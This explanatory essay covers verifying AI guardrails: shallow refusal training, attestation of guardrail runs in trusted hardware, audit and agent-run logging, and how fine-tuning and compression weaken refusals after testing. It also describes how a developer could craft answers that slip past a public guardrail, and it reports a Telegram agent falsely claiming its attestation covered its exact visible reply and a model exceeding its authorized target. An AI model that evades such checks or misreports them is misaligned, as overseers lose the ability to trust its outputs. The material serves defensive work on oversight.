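A model that declines a harmful request has also performed a check, but no separate gate enforces its decision, as with a rule in its instructions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training in two families of open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, acted mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

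Training had made those models likely to open with a refusal when a request was harmful, and an answer that begins with "I can't help with that" tends to continue as a refusal. If an answer began in some other way, the training had much less influence on the later tokens. The refusal therefore worked like a check on the prompt, with the result shown in the opening words, and it gave little protection if the answer turned harmful later. One of the remedies Qi and colleagues proposed is to limit how far later training can change a model's first tokens, which preserves the early refusal without extending it further into the answer.

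Later work tries to make the effect last. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares its training method, Staged-Competence, with a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The measurement stopped at position 128, about two seconds into an answer at 60 tokens a second, and used answers similar to the training data. The results therefore show that training can affect tokens well past the opening, but not that the effect lasts through a long answer.

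*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the model to reassess its answer for harm partway through, without changing its training. Chat models mark the start of each reply with special tokens. When software inserts these tokens in the middle of an answer, the model's internal values at that point separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the values at the last word it wrote. The separation improves as the answer gets longer, so the model can apparently register harm in its own text while continuing to write it.

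A small classifier has to read that signal, and software has to act on the result to stop the answer. This makes the refusal an ordinary streaming check, so the exposure formula applies. If the software inserts the marker every 100 tokens and releases text in between, the reader may receive 100 harmful tokens, plus whatever the model writes before the software stops it.

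## Proving that a check was run on a particular output

The gates described so far protect the people who operate them. Someone who uses another company's service cannot inspect its gate. Suppose the developer of a Telegram bot that gives financial advice advertises that a guardrail examines every answer. Users see only the text of an answer, which looks the same whether or not it was checked. The developer may have turned the guardrail off to save money, or misconfigured it without noticing. Even if the developer publishes the guardrail's source code, users can't tell whether the server runs it. Outsiders could inspect the server, but that would expose the agent's instructions, which developers often treat as trade secrets.

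### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement about which program it has loaded. This requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the server's operator should be unable to read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

1. The TEE loads a public program *f* and computes a measurement *m*, which is a digest of the program's code.
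2. The program receives an input *x*, and possibly a secret *s*, and produces a response *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
3. The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests an attestation.
4. The TEE signs *m* and *d* together with a key that the operator cannot access.
5. The user verifies the signature with a certificate from the TEE's maker. She computes the expected measurement from the published program and compares it with *m*. She then hashes the input she sent and the response she received, and compares the result with *d*.

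The program's public code determines what goes into the digest *d*, so an answer that never passed through the program has no valid attestation. Without *d*, the attestation would be a status approval for a machine. The signature would prove only that some TEE had loaded the program, and the operator could still answer the user from a different server.

As with Ana's payment, the protection depends on which fields the digest covers:

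| What the TEE signs | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|
| *m* only | a TEE loaded the guardrail program |
| *m* and a digest of the response | the program released this response to some input |
| *m* and a digest of the input and response | the program released this response to this input |
| the same, plus a one-time number from the user | the program released it for this request |

The second row is weak for short answers such as "Yes, that's safe", whose meaning depends on the question. The third row still lets the operator reuse an old answer and its attestation if the user repeats a question. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model produced an answer, includes a number chosen by the client to prevent this. Jin and colleagues create a fresh attestation for each input, but the digest they describe has no such number.

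### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues wanted to prove that a guardrail had run and still keep the developer's agent private. They put the guardrail and its settings in a wrapper program whose code is public. The TEE measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the agent as a secret input, so the measurement is the same for every agent and reveals nothing about the one inside. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls must all pass through the wrapper.

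A prototype runs OpenClaw agents in Nitro Enclaves, the TEE on Amazon's AWS cloud. A small proxy program inside the enclave is the agent's only connection to a language model, so the proxy can apply the guardrail to everything that passes between the agent and the model. The prototype doesn't stream its answers, which avoids the exposure problem described in the previous section.

The prototype was tested by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time. The changed code produced the wrong measurement, the changed attestation failed the signature check, and the changed response did not match its digest. Hash functions and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the prototype uses them correctly.

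The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier, and Loki, a program that looks up factual claims on the web. These are the average times:

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the response (content-safety test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (fact-checking test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

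Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took five. Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%, which matches only the two content-safety rows. The average of all four rows is 30%. The total delay for a content-safety answer is about one second, which most people would accept from a chatbot. The fact check adds more than four seconds to a wait that was already long.

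The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $138 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $7.50 a month) for an ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. The increase is 18.5-fold because the ordinary server is tiny, while the enclave needs a machine with enough memory to hold its whole operating system and all its software. The added cost would be much smaller for a developer who already rents a machine that large.

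### An attested answer on Telegram

In the team's Telegram demonstration, the agent calls an attestation tool with its intended response as the argument, receives an attestation of that text and then replies to the user. The digest omits the user's question, so this version offers only the protection in the second row of the first table.

In the published conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token. The agent's visible reply begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The model apparently wrote its answer twice in slightly different words. If the transcript is exact, a user who hashed the visible reply would find that the hash did not match the attestation.

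This would do little harm here, since both versions give the same advice and both passed through the guardrail. But the agent also told the user that the attestation contained "the exact response above" and that it had been verified. The user can't rely on that statement because it comes from the agent she is trying to check. In the main design, the wrapper attests the response it returns, so the model can't rephrase it.

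### Proof of checking is not proof of safety

In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe content. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. The 46% of unsafe examples it missed would still have received valid attestations, because the guardrail did run on them.

Users can verify a guardrail only if its code is public, but a dishonest developer can then study that code and build an agent whose misleading answers get past the guardrail. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and recommend, since few users will judge the code themselves. The attestation can let users trust the guardrail instead of the developer, but somebody still has to find out whether the guardrail works.

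### Attesting an audit result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses TEEs to link an answer to an earlier test of the model that wrote it. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the provider cannot prepare the model for them, and the provider wants to keep the model's weights secret. Both encrypt their material and upload it to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and digests of the model, the test code and the test data. This statement goes into a public log.

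When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and compares its digest with the one in the log. It then returns the answer with an attestation that names the model, prompt, answer and audit score. The user knows that the audited model produced the answer, but no guardrail has checked the answer itself. The prototype's model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases in one benchmark. A user who received one of these outputs would still get a valid attestation with the model's audit score. The audit is therefore still a status approval, although the attestation identifies the model much more reliably than a provider's claim does.

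The prototype ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because Nitro Enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU). It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but by their prices that ratio applies to an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, or about 48 times as much for the enclave. They expect TEEs that include a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

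### Attesting every step of an agent's run

An attestation of an agent's final answer does not necessarily show what the agent did to reach it. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) records the agent's whole run. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, which the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up so that developers can test systems under supervision before release.

A planner model turns the user's prompt into an ordered list of expected tool calls, along with the operating-system functions they may use, the applicable regulations and the conditions for stopping. The trusted execution environment (TEE) attests this plan. A second model then carries out the task, and a monitor inside the TEE compares each proposed call with the expected call at that position. The monitor blocks any call that differs and records every call and verdict.

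Attesting each entry separately would leave a gap, because the remaining attestations would still be valid if someone removed an entry. KNOX therefore links the entries in a hash chain:

```
c_i = H( c_(i−1) ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i )
```

Here *m_i* is the digest of entry *i*, *seq_i* is its position and ‖ joins values together. Suppose an agent reads a patient's test results, tries to send them to a marketing company but is blocked by the monitor, and then sends them to an insurer, as planned. If the provider deletes the entry for the blocked action before giving the record to a regulator, every later value in the chain changes, and the last one no longer matches the value the TEE signed. One hardware signature, which takes about four milliseconds, covers the whole record, including the branches created by subagents.

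In the tests, the monitor blocked every tool call that deviated from the plan and allowed every call that followed it. This is what an exact comparison should do, and the tools were placeholders that returned prepared responses. The published example plan includes an expected email with a recipient but no text, so it is unclear how the comparison handles a message that the agent writes during the run.

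Judging compliance with privacy law requires interpretation, so KNOX uses a language model as the judge. The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure with two of the three models that carried out tasks, and 81.8% with the third. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The attestation identifies the judge, its input and its output, but the output may still be wrong.

The monitor also can't inspect actions inside a tool. In a test with 100 unauthorized uses of operating-system functions, the monitor alone stopped 74, and filters in the operating system stopped the rest. The hardware signature covers the list of permitted functions but doesn't directly prove that the operating system installed the filters. Duddu and colleagues leave that proof to future work.

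They report an overhead below 1%. This figure excludes the overhead of running in a TEE, which they estimate at under 7% from earlier benchmarks, and appears to count the judge's running time as part of the normal workload. It is good evidence that keeping and signing the record adds little overhead, but the checks themselves can add much more.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program produced a certain result without revealing the program's secret data. Its security depends on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them as a digest does. It then expresses the model's computation as equations and proves that they all hold.

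Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the sumcheck protocol reduces checking a claimed sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must answer with a simple polynomial consistent with the previous round. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false claim will almost certainly fail one of them. For functions that are awkward to express as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

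Verifying a proof usually takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing one is much slower, though speeds have improved a lot. Xia and colleagues give the figure for the older system zkLLM. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a newer system and describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | yes |
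| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 111, in batches | yes |

The systems ran on different GPUs, so the speeds are not directly comparable. FlashProve's figure also counts the text the model reads. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one generated token, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply.

Sable needs 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents of computing to prove 4,096 tokens. The proving time is 41 to 50 times what ordinary inference in the same integer arithmetic takes to generate what the proof covers. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the time an eight-GPU server needs to read the same text. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure and not a replacement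 for ordinary serving.

These systems prove that a model produced an answer, not that a guardrail checked it. But a guardrail classifier is also a model, so a provider could use the same approach to prove the guardrail's verdict on a particular response. Sable took 253 seconds for four sequences, which suggests a fixed overhead of about 39 seconds plus 54 seconds per sequence. By this rough estimate, a guardrail a quarter of the size, such as Llama Guard, might need at least ten seconds to prove a check that took half a second in Jin and colleagues' test.

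The proof also has to cover the model the provider serves. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between runs, so Sable and FlashProve generate proofs for a version that uses only integers. Sable's integer version gave the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that served the original would often have no valid proof for its answer, so it has to serve the integer version and accept some loss of accuracy.

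Checking only a sample of the computation takes less compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. The paper's own sampling method took only milliseconds but produced a larger proof. Song's design also uses samples and lets the provider serve its normal floating-point model, but by default its guarantee tolerates violations in just under half of the computation or just under half of the generated tokens. That can be enough to detect the substitution of a cheaper model, which would change almost all of the computation. It is far too loose for a safety check, because changing one number in an answer can make a safe dose dangerous.

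### What the user still has to trust

Attestation requires trusting whoever makes the TEE. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon provides the cloud service, measures the program and protects the signing key, so a user has to trust Amazon for all three. Duddu and colleagues leave attacks by people with physical access to the machine out of scope, although researchers have recently extracted secrets from TEEs by intercepting traffic to the memory chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each user can choose which maker to trust. This strengthens the evidence, but a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the model or the test.

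In Jin and colleagues' prototype, the main model and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers. The attested program determines which request goes to Llama Guard and can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but it can't verify which model that service ran. The user therefore has proof that the program requested a safety verdict, but has to trust another company for the verdict itself. Running the classifier inside the TEE would remove this dependence, though it can be slow without a GPU, as Schnabl and colleagues' prototype showed.

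The measured program may also contain flaws. The private agent is added after the measurement, so if it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail while the measurement stays correct. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to written instructions that cannot execute. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the TEE's maker, but the program must still be correct, because a flawed program's output can also be proved.

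Finally, the user's own software has to block answers that lack a valid attestation. Otherwise, a developer can skip the guardrail without needing to forge one. An app could verify each attestation automatically in about five milliseconds and withhold any answer that fails, so users wouldn't have to compare digests by hand.

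## Safety approvals of whole models

Most safety results don't identify the exact model they apply to, unlike an audit result signed inside a trusted execution environment. Before a release, a developer usually tests a model for dangerous abilities and willingness to help with harmful requests, then announces that the product has passed its safety evaluation. This announcement is a status approval. It applies to one checkpoint, a saved version of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), run with the particular instructions, tools and safeguards used in testing. The developer can later change any of these and keep the product's name.

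### One name for two checkpoints

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes an attack by an Anthropic model on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

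A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint with the same name. The newer checkpoint completed the first network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first network could easily be chance. The second result is better evidence of a real change, since no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI concludes that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates. Readers of the April report would therefore need to know which checkpoint they were using, which they can't learn from the product name.

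Both results also depend on the test conditions. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and the April checkpoint was still improving at that limit. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It shows how much a result can depend on the harness, the software around a model, though it is not a safety test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

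| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different harnesses and different effort settings. The harness matters much more, accounting for 45 points at "high" effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

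ARC Prize labels both conditions, but coverage of the results can easily omit the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In a safety evaluation, a similar mix-up could lead evaluators to rate a model below a danger threshold that it exceeds once a customer gives it better software.

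A safety approval should also specify which safeguards were active during testing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases in one test, and Astra in 0%. The wording doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards. A test without safeguards measures only the model. If safeguards are active, the result applies to the whole product and is no longer valid once someone changes a filter.

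To bind an evaluation to what the testers ran, its record would need at least these fields:

```
weights:        digest of the checkpoint files
precision:      number format of the weights and working memory
instructions:   digest of the system prompt
tools:          names, versions and permissions
safeguards:     filters, versions and thresholds
test setup:     harness, token limit, number of attempts
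```

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A gate could compare the first five fields with the configuration about to go live. It can't do the same for the test setup, because customers will use the model in ways the testers did not try. Someone has to judge whether the test was demanding enough.

### Fine-tuning after the test

Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Several experiments show that fine-tuning on harmless examples can change how a model responds to harmful requests.

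Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary questions and answers, after removing anything about safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples, and saved 150 checkpoints. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of 440 harmful requests that the models fulfilled. In the most extreme example, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Testing one fine-tuned model therefore doesn't reliably show how safe another will be, even if the same developer trains it on the same data.

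The cause seems to be the new content more than the training procedure. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than the models they trained on human answers.

The change isn't always in the same direction. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. They compared 357 models, including the originals and versions trained with different settings, and tested them in English and in the language of the fine-tuning.

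Gemma-3-4B's results show why the language of a safety test matters. When tested in English, its compliance with harmful requests hardly changed after English fine-tuning and generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages. But the version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original had. A company that repeated only the English test would have missed this increase. Qwen3-0.6B mostly became less compliant with harmful requests, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the model rather than made it safer.

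Fine-tuning can also make a model's safety harder to score automatically. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models can answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe could depend on the benchmark or the judge. Someone therefore needs to read a sample of the answers before accepting the new score.

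### Compression after the test

Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. People who run models on laptops and phones usually run a compressed copy, often from a third party. They tend to check that the copy still writes well and assume that it still refuses the same requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of six models and various number formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit compression. Four examples:

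| Model and method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |

Compression is unlikely to have made the first model write much better, so its quality score was probably a crude measure. Developers nevertheless use this kind of measure to approve compressed copies. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar mismatch with medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best of the five models tested, yet its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% when it was compressed to 4 bits. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10.2% to 74.9% before compression.

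Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked why such studies disagree. Kaya registered the main tests in advance and compared 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals. The copies behaved differently:

- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe when its reply had already begun to comply. It continued into harmful content for 24.2% of 562 requests, up from 18.0%. Human labels suggested a larger rise of about 19 points, with an interval from 6 to 33.
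- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. When it began its own replies to 400 disguised harmful requests, it complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, refused much less often than the original. The studies used different compression methods and prompts, so both results can be right.

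To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise of equal size. The average change in behaviour was then close to zero, whereas scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding. Neither the number of bits nor a standard measure of text prediction was enough to predict it. The popular Q4_K_M format affected neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each compressed copy with its original.

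Even a digest of the weights can miss a relevant change. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate values for the earlier text in a working memory called the key-value cache. An operator can compress this cache without touching the model's files. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often several models refused 320 harmful requests at different cache settings:

| Cache precision | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
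|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65.3% | 72.8% | 35.6% |
| 4 bits | 65.0% | 73.1% | 33.4% |
| 3 bits | 76.6% | 71.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 bits | 34.7% | 13.4% | 18.4% |

Overall refusal rates can hide changes in individual answers. At 4 bits, Mistral's refusal rate fell by only about two points, but it complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. It also began to refuse requests it had previously complied with, which offset most of the drop.

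### When the law requires a new assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. The act requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026) explains the term in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose work on the subject received support or input from Apple, Microsoft and other members. A modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

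A provider can therefore update a system without a new assessment if the initial one covered the update, or if the update affects neither the system's compliance nor its purpose. The act explicitly provides for systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider has set the changes in advance and documented them. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment.

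Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. If the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces its language model with a newer version, the tool may make noticeably different predictions for the same purpose. Schnurr writes that the classification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates, and suggests that the European Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count.

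These rules don't apply yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Another law firm, Cobalt, adds that systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and that the regulation doesn't define "substantial" here. This gives companies a reason not to redesign an old system, even when a redesign would make it safer.

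General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice for them, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to report why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. Developers must update the report if something materially undermines that justification, such as a large gain in capability from further training or access to new tools. If they make such a change deliberately, they must complete the update before release. Updates for smaller changes can wait, though the code generally expects one at least every six months for a developer's most capable model.

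These duties usually don't apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat the company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples uses far less than that, but it was enough for the fourfold increase in Portuguese.

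The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes in the original application. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will retrain and test the software, and what risks the change could bring. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should include acceptance criteria for the tests. The manufacturer can release a listed change without a new application if it follows the plan and meets the criteria. A change outside the plan may need a new application under the ordinary rules.

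Developers also set their own triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how people can use an existing one, such as access to fine-tuning. It also covers smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had numerical triggers, including a fourfold increase in effective computing power and six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports.

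| Rule | What may change without a new assessment |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | changes foreseen in the first assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose |
| EU code for general-purpose models | changes that leave the report's safety justification intact, until the next regular update |
| FDA change control plan | listed modifications that pass the agreed tests |
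| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | updates that the existing safety reports still reasonably cover |

Three of these rules contain a circular step. To find out whether an update has affected compliance or undermined the earlier justification, a developer often has to run the safety tests that the rule might otherwise let it skip. Capability-based triggers also miss many of the compressed models above, which became less safe without becoming more capable. The FDA's plan largely avoids this problem because each listed modification must pass its tests before release.

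### What a signature on a model shows

A company that has tested one checkpoint must make sure it deploys the same one. OpenSSF's model-signing project provides a standard way to do this. The signing software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the files against the signed manifest to detect changed weights or replaced configuration files.

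SLSA, a separate framework for software supply chains, tracks where a file came from. Its provenance record identifies the file by its digest and describes the process and inputs that produced it. At the first of its three build levels, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps the developer controls.

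If a third party compresses a signed model, the new files have different digests, so the original signature no longer matches. The third party can sign the copy and publish a provenance record that names the original as an input. A user can then verify who made the copy and from which model, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests. The signature and provenance record could both be valid even if refusals had fallen by 68 points.

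Signing becomes useful for safety when a gate also compares the digest with the one in an evaluation record. The signature covers only files, so if the system prompt, filters and cache precision are server settings, the operator has to record and compare them separately. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its files, so they have to trust the operator's comparison or ask for an attestation.

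### Testing every version or approving a range

Testing every version in full would tie each result most closely to the version people use, but it is expensive. Ten attempts at AISI's first network can take up to a billion tokens. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, for one harness and one effort setting. A developer who changes a system prompt every week can't repeat the full set of tests each time, and a security fix may be too urgent to wait for them.

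A smaller test of refusals is much cheaper, but it has to allow for noise. In Kaya's experiments, even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not change significantly, received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. A gate that rejected any changed verdict would reject almost every update. It should compare overall rates instead. If both versions answer the same *n* prompts, and a share *c* of the verdicts differ, the 95% margin of error for a small change in the rate is roughly:

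```
margin = 2 × √(c / n)
```

About 18% of verdicts on 562 prompts differed between Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy, which gives a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. A test of that size would reliably catch the larger losses that Kadadekar found. The developer would need about 7,200 prompts to narrow the margin to one point.

Kadadekar also proposes a screen for deciding which compressed copies need a direct safety test. It measures how much the wording of refusals has changed. Of the 45 copies it scored, it passed 23 and flagged all ten that had a serious or nearly serious hidden loss. But Kadadekar chose the cutoff on the same data, and the screen needs recalibration before use on other systems.

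Approving a range of changes in advance takes even less work but, like any standing permission, it covers versions that nobody has seen yet. "Any 4-bit copy" would be a bad range because copies with the same number of bits can behave very differently, and "any fine-tuning on harmless data" would be no better. The approach is sound when the approval specifies a test that each version must pass, as in the FDA's plans, and the test covers the languages and tools that customers use.

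It seems reasonable to skip testing when the digests and settings exactly match the evaluation record, and to run a fixed set of safety tests after any change to the weights, precision, instructions or safeguards. New tools, a better harness or a clear gain in capability would require a full evaluation, because the old tests may no longer be hard enough. A full evaluation would also be needed after a long period of small updates that each passed when compared only with the previous version.

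A range also covers only the system whose developer defined it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The risk software's vendor recalibrates it within an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed that system. The vendor's tests would not reveal this problem unless they included the ward system.
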